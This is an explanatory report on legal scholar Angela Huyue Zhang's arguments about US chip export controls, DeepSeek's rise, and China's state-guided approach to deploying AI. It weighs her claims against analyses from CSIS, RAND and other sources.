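# Angela Huyue Zhang on US–China AI competition, export controls and DeepSeek

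## Who is Angela Huyue Zhang, and what is the dispute over chips about?

Angela Huyue Zhang is a law professor at the University of Southern California (USC) who studies how China governs its technology companies. Since early 2025 she has also criticized US chip export controls, which since October 2022 have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The United States adopted the controls to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence, but Zhang thinks they strengthened the industry they targeted. She came to this debate from competition law, and her view owes much to her earlier theory of why Chinese regulation swings between lax and harsh.

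### Career and books

Zhang grew up in what she calls a "second-tier" city in mainland China and was the first in her family to attend college, according to the USC news profile *From TikTok to tech policy* (Hardesty, 2026). She studied law at Peking University and then at the University of Chicago, where she wrote her doctorate on the economics of China's antimonopoly law under Richard Posner, a judge known for bringing economics into American legal reasoning. She practiced law for six years. Her faculty page, *Angela Zhang* (USC Gould School of Law), lists bankruptcy work at Debevoise & Plimpton in New York and antitrust work at Cleary Gottlieb in Brussels. She taught at King's College London from 2013 and at the University of Hong Kong from 2017 to 2024, when she moved to USC, according to her curriculum vitae (Zhang, 2024).

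Zhang's seven years in Hong Kong matter for her method. In early 2025 she told Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, that field research in China keeps getting harder and that nobody can really understand the country without being there. In the interview, *China's Tech Tightrope*, she describes drawing on conversations with contacts in Chinese industry, empirical work on court cases, and secondary literature. Outsiders cannot easily check the conversations, which is a reason for caution when she explains what Chinese officials wanted.

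Her first book, *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021), is about competition law. In a review, Kang credited it with shedding light on both how companies comply with Chinese rules and how American and European authorities treat China. Her second, *High Wire* (2024), moves from antitrust to the regulation of large technology companies in general. She writes a regular column for the commentary site Project Syndicate, where much of her argument about chips and DeepSeek first appeared.

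Zhang calls herself "very neutral" and treats this as a brand. She told Cognitive Revolution that scholarship is a product and that there is demand for someone equally critical of both governments. She said *High Wire* could have had a subtitle about how China had messed things up for itself, and she accuses Washington of becoming more like Beijing in its effort to contain China. She still holds firm views on the questions that divide the two governments. Labenz warned his listeners that several of her opinions were highly controversial, and he did not accept that DeepSeek's success had shown the chip controls to be futile.

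### The dynamic pyramid model

*High Wire* centers on the dynamic pyramid model, which sorts everyone involved in Chinese regulation into four groups. The leadership, formally the Politburo but in practice Xi Jinping, is at the top. Regulators come next, comprising the central ministries and agencies and the local governments of 31 provincial-level units. Firms are third, and the people who use their platforms, such as online merchants, delivery workers and consumers, are at the base.

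Other countries have the same four groups, but Zhang argues that countries differ in who can push back. Technology companies in Europe routinely take the European Commission to court and occasionally win, and officials there don't hold it against them. She thinks business has the upper hand in the United States, where, after years of congressional hearings, the only law disciplining a large platform was the one against TikTok. In China, companies almost never confront an agency directly.

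Zhang calls this ordering *hierarchy*, and it helps to explain the model's other two traits, *volatility* and *fragility*. Chinese regulators answer to the leaders above them, so they spend much of their effort working out what those leaders want. An agency has little reason to restrain a successful company while the leaders appear to favor growth. When the leaders' priorities change, the agencies follow, and courts and lobbies do little to slow them. This makes regulation volatile, with long periods of laxity interrupted by sudden harshness. The system is also fragile, because problems grow during the lax years as they reach the leaders' attention late, and the eventual correction does damage of its own.

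Her main example is the crackdown that began in late 2020. For about a decade before it, Chinese consumer internet companies had enjoyed what she calls a honeymoon, and light oversight had let the sector become nearly a duopoly of Alibaba and Tencent. By late 2020, Ant Group, the financial technology company that Jack Ma had spun off from Alibaba, was preparing the largest stock market listing in history. Zhang puts Ant's valuation at $320 billion, more than JPMorgan's at the time. Ant sold all kinds of financial services but insisted it was a technology company. The authorities suspended the listing at the last moment.

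Many accounts blame a speech in which Ma criticized regulators. Zhang thinks the speech contributed, but she gives more weight to the tension between Ant and the financial regulators. She has some sympathy for the regulators, because one entrepreneur controlled more than half of a company whose collapse could have shaken the financial system.

The ride-hailing company Didi was another target. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the internet, asked Didi to postpone its US listing over data security, but Didi went ahead. Two days after the listing, the agency opened a cybersecurity review, a procedure normally meant for purchases of equipment, and the shares fell by more than 10 percent. Chinese media then began to portray Didi as a traitor that gave sensitive data to Washington. Censorship usually mutes the complaints of ordinary users, who form the base of the pyramid, but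 the government can amplify them when it wants public support for its actions.

The campaign eased after about 18 months. According to Zhang, it had wiped trillions from the market value of Chinese technology companies and driven away private investors who might have funded rivals to the two giants. As a result, few new companies entered a sector that already lacked competition.

The model fits this episode well, but Zhang developed it mainly from the technology sector. She has also applied it to China's pandemic policy and property crisis. It is more useful for explaining why a lax period ends abruptly than for predicting when. This limits its use for AI, where in early 2025 she judged Chinese regulation to be very lax again.

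Zhang has since applied the same terms to the United States. She argues that because presidents have wide discretion in foreign affairs, American policy toward China also rests on concentrated power, swings back and forth, and produces results at odds with its aims. The comparison may be limited, since Congress and the courts still have a say in American policy, but the history of the chip controls offers many examples of the swings she describes.

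### Four years of chip controls

Developers need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia is the leading supplier of chips that provide it. On October 7, 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for total processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together.

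*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on interviews with officials and industry sources to explain a flaw in the ban's drafting. The ban covered a chip only if it crossed both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by bringing a chip below just one. Officials assumed that a new design would take years and that Chinese buyers would meanwhile make do with the V100, a chip from 2017. But Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on its A100 to reduce the interconnect speed, left the processing power alone, and sold the result as the A800. With minor re-engineering, it turned the newer H100 into the H800.

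Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022. It did not bar the two chips until October 2023. In the intervening year, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China, including some chips of little use for AI. Since November 17, 2023, the revised rules have also required sellers to get a license to supply controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates. The US government reaffirmed this requirement in 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

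Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip with far less processing power that stayed within the new limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked H20 sales by requiring a license. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. After a summit with Xi later that year, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a much stronger chip.

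The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, formally changed its policy on January 15, 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then the office had presumed that it would refuse such applications. Now it would judge them case by case, provided that the chip scored below 21,000 on total processing performance (a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic) and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters had to certify that American customers would face no delays and that shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips. The arrangement also included a 25 percent tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way from the factory in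 Taiwan.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing then delayed the imports. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under Chinese import licenses. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that by November around 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, but on November 17 it said it was no longer shipping them and did not explain why. Any account of the controls has to include the Chinese government's own restrictions. It wants less dependence on American technology, and it was limiting imports of chips that its companies wanted and the United States had agreed to sell.

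The newest rule covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely, without bringing them into China. These companies had been renting computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, and American investigators suspected one provider, Singapore-based Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that critics in Congress had called cloud access a loophole in the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the government aimed to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments.

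The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster set out its terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. That equals about 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000 units each, a small cluster by the standards of the leading AI companies. Data centers that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme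 the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor declined to enforce.

As of December 2026, the United States still refuses by default to license sales of its most advanced chips to China. It will consider applications for the H200 and weaker chips, and it requires a license when Chinese companies rent controlled chips abroad in bulk. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

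### DeepSeek and the shock of January 2025

Zhang's criticism of the controls found a large audience because of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that few people in the West had heard of before 2025. It is an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng in 2015 that traded using machine learning. Such firms often run their own data centers and work obsessively to make them faster. By mid-2022, before the controls began, High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, could match that number. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 to pursue artificial general intelligence.

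On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. A week after the release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether advanced AI would need as many expensive chips as they had thought. Nvidia later recovered most of that loss, and the fall is better evidence of investors' surprise than of DeepSeek's achievement.

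Zhang was surprised mainly by how surprised others were by DeepSeek. She told Cognitive Revolution that the company had started a price war among Chinese AI companies in mid-2024, and that people in China called it the Pinduoduo of AI, after the discount retailer that owns Temu. She saw R1 as an example of making a known technology cheaper and more accessible, which she thinks Chinese companies do very well. She did not consider it a scientific breakthrough on the level of the neural network or the transformer, the design behind modern language models. She credited the innovation to private businesses, not the state.

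DeepSeek brought together the main questions on which Zhang takes a position. She argues that export controls gave Chinese entrepreneurs and the Chinese state a shared interest in replacing American technology, and she expects a surprise like DeepSeek in semiconductors within a few years. In judging what wins the AI race, she puts less weight than most people in Washington on inventing the strongest model, and more on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. She is gloomier about whether the two countries can cooperate to keep AI safe. She told Labenz that the biggest obstacle is that no disaster has yet frightened their leaders into cooperating.

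## Did US chip controls help to produce DeepSeek?

Zhang argues that the chip controls backfired by strengthening Chinese AI. Her argument combines two mechanisms that need separate evidence. The first is that Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, so they learned to use software to get more out of the chips they had. The second is that once these companies could no longer count on foreign suppliers, they came to share the state's interest in building domestic chips. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 is relevant mainly to the software mechanism, because the company trained its V3 model on American chips.

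Zhang stated the software mechanism most plainly in an op-ed that CSIS quotes, writing that "China's achievements in efficiency are no accident" and calling them a direct response to the tightening restrictions. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after DeepSeek released R1, similarly argued that the rules might be speeding up the progress they were meant to impede.

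On hardware, Zhang said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that companies that cannot get advanced foreign technology have to innovate, and have to work with the government to do it. She has a low opinion of what the Chinese state achieves alone. State money for semiconductors, she said, had brought corruption scandals and little progress, and China had come to rely on Huawei, a private company. In her account, the controls gave the state the willing private partners that its spending had failed to produce.

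### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's low reported costs did much to make the software mechanism persuasive. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's researchers counted the GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) used to train V3, released a month before R1, and priced each at $2, their assumed hourly rent for an H800.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
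|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which shapes how it responds to users | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figures are consistent with one another. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, so pre-training took just under two months.

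DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the total excludes their earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. (CSIS also lists post-training among the omissions, but DeepSeek's table includes it.) The total also prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them only for the final run. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That is nearly 300 times DeepSeek's total, but it covers equipment used for many runs rather than the price of a single training run. Although V3's final run was cheap, a company with only $6 million could not have produced the model.

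### Designing around a slower chip

Some of the savings came from engineering that suited the H800. V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a model in which most layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

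The drawback is heavy traffic between chips, because each token goes to eight of 256 experts, which sit on different chips. Within each of DeepSeek's eight-chip servers, the chips exchange data over NVLink, which Nvidia had slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second on the H800 to comply with the controls. Between servers, data travels over InfiniBand, a slower network. In practice, DeepSeek got about 160 gigabytes per second in one direction from NVLink and about 40 from each InfiniBand link.

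If a token's eight experts sat on eight different servers, the token would have to cross InfiniBand, the slow network between servers, eight times. DeepSeek's researchers therefore put 32 experts on each of eight servers and let each token use experts on at most four of them. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside. This halves the worst-case traffic on InfiniBand. Communication still took about as long as computation, so the researchers also wrote a scheduling algorithm, DualPipe, that runs both at the same time.

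The four-server limit relieves the links between servers, whereas the controls had slowed the links inside them, so H100s on the same network would have met the same bottleneck. The controls more clearly influenced the decision by Zhao and colleagues to avoid *tensor parallelism* in training. This common technique splits the arithmetic of a single layer among several chips, which must then exchange partial results constantly, and that was inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink. By contrast, the mixture-of-experts design saves computation on any chip. The controls shaped part of DeepSeek's engineering, but they probably don't explain most of the savings.

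### Three objections from CSIS

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, accepts that Chinese companies favored efficiency research suited to the H800 because it was their most attractive option. He has three objections to what Zhang concludes from this.

He first points out that every leading AI company, American or Chinese, was already seeking efficiency and had strong financial reasons to do so. High-Flyer had been doing so since before the controls. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim support him in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They write that over 12 years, better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and that DeepSeek's gains fit this trend. They add that if scarcity drove innovation, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. This argument counts against the software mechanism but not the hardware one. It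 is also the objection that Zhang comes closest to answering, in a column discussed below.

Allen also objects that the right comparison is with a China that had faced no controls. When he wrote, the largest AI cluster in the world was xAI's in Memphis, with 200,000 H100s, about a hundred times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Before the controls, leading Chinese companies had spent nearly as much on data centers as American ones, so he thinks it entirely possible that China would be ahead by now without the controls. Nobody can observe that alternative, but people at DeepSeek have given reasons to take it seriously. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He also said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Zhao and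 colleagues report that DeepSeek designed a network for up to 16,384 chips but deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints."

Liang's complaint is compatible with the software mechanism, since a shortage can hurt a company and still make it inventive. But Zhang also says the controls had the opposite of their intended effect. That is true only if Chinese AI is stronger than it would have been with free access to chips. Lin and Heim argue that scarcity also limits how many experiments a company can run, and so how many discoveries it makes. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs could apply them on much larger clusters. In her February 2025 column, Zhang says only that clever software can "at least partly" make up for weaker hardware. She does not say how far China would have got without the controls.

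The same comparison supports Zhang's argument about hardware. If Nvidia's chips had been freely available, Chinese chipmakers would have struggled to find customers. Hao Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, says in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that domestic suppliers had less than 10 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before the 2022 controls and nearly 50 percent three years later. He attributes this to a "sense of urgency" that the controls created. Blanding and Wen (2026) likewise warn in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* that cutting off a technology can spur the breakthroughs that sanctions aim to prevent. But Chen also thinks American policy has slowed China's leading language model developers. The controls may therefore have held back Chinese models while helping Chinese chipmakers.

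The market share partly reflects Beijing's own limits on Nvidia imports, and a larger share does not mean that the chips are as good. Huawei also already had reason to want independence, because the first Trump administration had sanctioned it years before the chip controls. The controls most likely strengthened Huawei's existing effort and brought it more customers.

Allen's remaining objection is that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so any chip it did not sell to China went to another buyer, usually an American one. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive to take their money. Zhang could be right about both mechanisms, and the controls could still have widened the American lead by giving American companies more chips. Her column does not address this point. The objection weakens if the shortage ends,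 but the conditions protecting American buyers of the H200 suggest that Washington was still worried about supply in January 2026.

Lin and Heim also object on timing. DeepSeek bought its A100s before the controls and its H800s while they were still legal. If Washington had closed that gap sooner, they write, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. V3 is therefore poor evidence that tight controls fail. It also poses a problem for Zhang's argument, because DeepSeek made its most famous advances when the shortage was fairly mild.

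Later events support her more. Allen and the RAND authors both expected the controls to have more effect over time. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on its next major model, DeepSeek estimates that it trails the best American models by three to six months in reasoning. It also reports that V4's larger version needs only 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor when handling a million tokens of text. Three years of controls had not opened a wide gap in models, and DeepSeek was still finding large savings in computation. But throughout this period smugglers evaded the controls and Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, so it remains unclear how Chinese developers would do under controls that worked.

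### Competition and upstream profits

Zhang answers the point that everyone was seeking efficiency most fully in her February 2025 Project Syndicate column, *DeepSeek's disruption of the AI industry is about market, not great-power, competition*. She agrees that American companies knew cheaper models were possible. Researchers in the United States had published on the subject, and DeepSeek cited some of their work. Several other Chinese companies had built efficient models, but she argues that American developers were much less interested and calls this "a deliberate business choice."

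Her explanation draws on competition law. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for AI chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated the cloud services that rent out those chips. These upstream companies, as Zhang calls them, had also invested in downstream developers, as Microsoft did in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic. She argues that because the upstream companies profited from rising demand for computing power, they had less reason to make models that needed less of it. She sees DeepSeek as an ingenious start-up challenging an oligopoly and thinks the American AI industry would benefit from the competition.

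Allen's evidence does not fit the claim that American labs neglected efficiency. CSIS quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that companies devote their efficiency gains entirely to training smarter models. If so, American labs were pursuing efficiency but using the gains to improve their models, while DeepSeek passed more of its gains on as lower prices. Zhang may be right that American companies had little desire for a price war, but that is a narrower claim than saying they had little interest in efficiency research.

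Her argument about incentives also fits some companies better than others. Nvidia gains when developers need more chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing power, and Zhang herself stressed in the interview that OpenAI was losing money. A lab in that position has a strong reason to cut its computing bill unless its investors discourage it, and she offers no evidence that they did. Cheaper models also did not reduce demand for chips and computing power as her argument assumes. After R1's release, the largest American data center companies announced spending for 2025 that was nearly 50 percent above the previous year's record, and the price of renting an H100 rose. Nvidia's investors plainly did not foresee this, and the companies may not have either.

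This argument is also in tension with the backfire argument, and Zhang's column uses both. She credits the controls with spurring Chinese innovation, then concludes that DeepSeek's rise is about market competition. But if the price war of 2024 was already pushing Chinese companies to cut costs, they would have sought efficiency even with plenty of chips, and the controls would explain less of DeepSeek's rise. Competition and the controls could both have contributed, but the column gives no way to tell how much each mattered.

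### A DeepSeek moment for chips

Zhang bases her forecast of a DeepSeek-like surprise in semiconductors within a few years on the hardware mechanism. She told Cognitive Revolution that many in the industry put China a decade behind, but she was more optimistic because China has many capable engineers, some of whom had returned from the United States. She said the tech war would end after such a surprise because no other important obstacle would remain.

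The forecast is not yet due, but by the end of 2026 there was considerable evidence on it, mostly about DeepSeek and Huawei's Ascend chips. The most progress has been in inference, or running a finished model. DeepSeek's researchers tested V4's system for moving data between chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. The system overlaps communication with computation so well that they dropped V3's limit on how many servers a token can visit, and they say it can tolerate slower links. That reduces DeepSeek's dependence on fast links between chips, which the 2022 controls targeted.

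Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its main software tools on September 30. In December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, on Ascend chips for customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Leaving Nvidia still has drawbacks for developers. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, describes one widely used program for serving models as having only "partial and version-dependent" parity with the Nvidia version.

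Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training, Feng (2026) noted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*. The Shenzhen government said in June that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had been used to post-train the largest V4 model, as James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This was an advance, but post-training can be a small part of the work, and for V3 it took about 0.2 percent of the GPU-hours.

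The real test may come in 2027. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) says this could extend the companies' partnership from inference to full training. Chen has said that DeepSeek did not train V4 on Nvidia hardware, but this is hard to reconcile with Li's account, which implies that DeepSeek has not yet done full training on Ascend chips.

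Training one strong model on Huawei chips would still not show that China can make enough of them. CSIS judged in early 2025 that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, would probably stay several generations behind for many years without the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Some of Huawei's earlier supply came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had produced at least hundreds of thousands of controlled chip dies for it, according to RAND. Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028, but they also write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs." ByteDance and Tencent were still taking Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 when Beijing let them, which suggests that domestic chips did not yet meet their needs.

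Zhang's forecast of a breakthrough therefore looks more plausible than it did in early 2025, at least for chip design and software, but her prediction that it would end the tech war looks weaker. If China had enough good chips of its own, Washington would lose its main source of leverage. But Beijing has also been restricting imports, and domestic alternatives would make it easier to continue.

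## How does Zhang think China could win without the best models?

Zhang thinks China could gain more from AI by building it into cheap machines and using them widely, even if the United States keeps the best chips and models. She argued this in a January 2026 Arab News column, *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage*. As AI moves from screens into physical products, she writes, a country needs cheap hardware to run it, software that companies keep updating as they learn from use, and infrastructure such as smart roads, charging stations and data centers. She thinks overcapacity, the ability to produce more than buyers will take at profitable prices, gives China an edge here, though economists usually count it among the country's worst weaknesses.

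### From surplus cars to driving data

Overcapacity begins with the incentives of local officials. Beijing has long rewarded them for meeting investment and output targets rather than for earning good returns on capital, and state banks have kept lending. So each province built up its own champions, first in industries such as steel and shipbuilding and more recently in batteries and electric cars.

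Electric cars are Zhang's main example of how this could help AI. Local governments subsidize carmakers, which together build more cars than buyers want and cut prices to sell them. Lower prices put more modern cars on the road, and over 60 percent of the electric cars sold in China now have driver assistance with partial automation, often at no extra charge. These cars record what their sensors detect, how drivers react and where the system fails, and carmakers can use the records to improve the software. Zhang concludes that overcapacity in effect subsidizes the collection of data. She calls the resulting loop a *data flywheel*, because better software should lead to more use and therefore more data.

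She sees the same pattern in drones and robots. At least 45 localities have announced industrial parks for drones. DJI has 70 to 80 percent of the world market for civilian drones and has cut prices in its Chinese online stores by more than 20 percent. It says its agricultural drones spray about a third of China's farmland. The delivery company Meituan has completed more than 600,000 orders by drone. Chinese factories install about 280,000 industrial robots a year, roughly half the world total, and domestic manufacturers supply nearly 60 percent of them.

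These figures are good evidence that China deploys machines on a huge scale, but weaker evidence for the last step, in which data from the machines improves the AI. Zhang gives no measure of how much Chinese driving software has improved, or how much of that is due to the extra cars. Overcapacity may even hinder this improvement, because it keeps many carmakers in business, and each learns only from its own cars unless they share their records. Many industrial robots also only repeat movements an engineer has programmed, so their data would do little to train a more general machine.

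For humanoid robots, the loop has barely started. A language model can learn from nearly free data on the internet, but there is no comparable store of data on how to fold clothes. *The Robotics Data Gap*, by the American think tank SCSP, describes hundreds of Chinese "cyber laborers" whose movements robots try to copy. China may well be ahead in producing such data. But people are producing it before the robots are widely used, whereas in Zhang's argument about cars, wide use comes first.

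### The platform state

Zhang's broader explanation is the *platform state*, an idea she developed with her husband, S. Alex Yang, a professor at London Business School. A platform company like Uber owns few of the cars on its service. It attracts drivers and riders, sets the rules and profits from their transactions. In a column published after China's annual parliamentary meetings in March 2026, Yang and Zhang argue that the Chinese state runs its technology industries in much the same way. Private companies own most of the assets and compete fiercely, while the state sets the direction, coordinates standards and helps find customers.

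They use the idea to explain how China can dominate industries in which its companies struggle to make money. China controls more than 80 percent of the solar panel supply chain, although many of its manufacturers are in financial trouble. BYD overtook Tesla as the largest maker of electric cars during a price war that hurt BYD's profits. Yang and Zhang think the country as a whole benefits through lower costs, integrated supply chains and faster learning.

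Zhang described the state's method as "grow, govern, and guard" in a mid-2026 interview, The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*. Growing a market means getting past the stage when few people join because few others have. One example, from the couple's appearance on Sinica's podcast *The Platform State*, is Beijing's green license plates for electric cars. The city rations new registrations, and it made these plates easier to get than those for gasoline cars. Shenzhen now buys humanoid robots before their uses are clear, and has them direct traffic. The state also reserved its subsidies for electric cars with Chinese batteries. Within about five years, according to Zhang, Chinese batteries had become cheaper than Japanese and Korean ones.

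Governing means managing the companies that join. China has more than 140 humanoid robot makers, and parts would cost them all more if each company used its own designs. To prevent this, the authorities got over 120 participants from business, academia and industry groups to work out shared standards, according to Yang and Zhang. The state also restrains some of the competition it has encouraged, for instance by requiring companies to pay their suppliers within 60 days.

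Once an industry has matured, Beijing turns to guarding it, trying to keep data, technology, capital and skilled people in China. Rules completed in early 2026 restrict transfers of vehicle data abroad, making it harder for foreign companies to train models on it. Yang and Zhang say this has delayed Tesla's rollout of advanced driver assistance in China. Officials also worry about "Singapore washing," in which a Chinese company moves abroad and sells directly to Western customers. Manus, which develops AI agents, moved from China to Singapore and sold itself to Meta, but the companies had to unwind the sale after Beijing objected.

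The Manus case fits the theory but also points to a drawback. Drivers can leave Uber when they like, but a Chinese founder who sees what happened to Manus may decide it is safer to start the next company outside China.

On Sinica, the couple discussed whether the platform state is just the East Asian developmental state under a new name. That older theory describes how Japan, South Korea and Taiwan industrialized after the Second World War, when officials steered private companies with cheap credit, protection from imports and pressure to export. Those countries used many of the same policies as the "grow" stage, and the battery rule is an ordinary local-content requirement. Zhang told The Innovator that China's industrial policy differs from that of other countries because it develops many linked industries together and lets companies compete before it backs the winners. The controls on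 data and researchers are probably the newest part. The platform state looks more like an update of the older theory than a replacement for it.

A more serious problem is that the theory makes failure hard to recognize. If a company's losses don't count against the system because the country gains in other ways, almost any loss can be called a success. Yang and Zhang admit that China's approach risks misguided investment, chronic overcapacity and widespread inefficiency, but they don't weigh these risks against the gains. More than 400 electric-car makers have left the market since 2018. Zhang sees such waves of bankruptcy as how the strongest companies emerge, but they could equally be an enormous waste of money.

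The theory is also more favorable to the Chinese system than *High Wire* was. In *High Wire*, hierarchy made regulation volatile and fragile. In The Innovator, Zhang lists a "tightly coupled, hierarchical bureaucracy" among the conditions for China's success, along with low resistance to official plans and state control of resources. Both accounts could be right, since a government that can build quickly can also make large mistakes quickly. But her writing on the platform state barely discusses the sudden reversals that her earlier model predicts.

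### Law as the sixth layer

The idea of the platform state grew out of a paper in which Zhang calls law the sixth layer of China's AI stack, the set of layers an AI product depends on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, counts five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, according to DIGITIMES's *China's AI 'five-layer cake'*. Adding law implies that an AI product needs suitable rules to work, just as it needs chips.

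This makes the most sense for physical AI. China regulates chatbots lightly, but a driverless taxi cannot operate until officials allow it on the road, and somebody has to decide who pays after a crash and what the car may record. A company that gets permission early can start collecting data early. Baidu received China's first permits for a fully driverless commercial taxi service in 2022. Within three years, Chinese companies had robotaxis in more than 20 cities at home and had entered markets in Europe and the Middle East. The government has also set up pilot zones with looser rules and is equipping roads with cameras and other devices that exchange data with cars.

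Zhang thinks China can deploy AI faster partly because it faces less public resistance. She told The Innovator that when a Waymo robotaxi hit a cat in the United States, press coverage set off a backlash against autonomous driving, whereas the Chinese state controls the media. Muted coverage probably does speed up deployment, but it also removes an early warning. Zhang's own pyramid model implies that problems grow when bad news is slow to reach the top. Officials have the power to open 20 cities to robotaxis, and after a serious crash they could use it to close all 20.

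### The state's stake in DeepSeek

In June 2026, Zhang applied the theory to a deal still under negotiation. China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was reportedly about to invest in DeepSeek, which had never taken outside money. Zhang thinks the fund wanted to increase demand for Chinese chips, and in The Wire China she called it naive to see the investment as simple support for a national champion. Developers around the world use DeepSeek's open-weight models, so if the models run well on Chinese chips, demand for those chips should rise. The fund had started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund, which aimed to reduce reliance on foreign chips. Zhang compares it to Alibaba, which has invested in AI start-ups partly by giving them credits for its own cloud service.

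The deal closed that month. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan himself, contrary to speculation that the semiconductor fund would lead the round. The largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to Dina (2026) in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*.

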